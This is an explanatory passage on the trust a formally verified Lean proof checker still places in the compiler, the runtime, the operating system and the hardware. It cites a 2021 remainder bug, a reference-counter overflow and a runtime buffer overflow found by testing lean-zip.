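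A proof about source code still relies on trusting everything that runs the code. For compiled Lean programs, *Type Checking in Lean 4* lists the compiler, any replacements for Lean functions, the operating system and the hardware. The remainder bug of 2021 shows how this could affect even a finished Lean4Lean. The correctness proof uses the Lean definition of the remainder function, which makes 1 mod 0 equal to 1. The compiled checker would presumably call a C function from Lean's runtime instead, and if that function returned 0, the proof would not apply to what the computer did.

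Lean4Lean depends on the same reference counters that Selsam's exploit overflowed. Lean's runtime has had other faults that a proof about the checker would not cover. Automated tests ran the code of lean-zip, a compression library written in Lean, nearly 106 million times, and the most serious bug they found was a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, not in the library.

Candle's proof removes the compiler from the trusted base, but it still relies on a mathematical model of the processor, which doesn't cover faulty chips or memory errors. Repeating the check on another computer is an easy way to guard against these faults.
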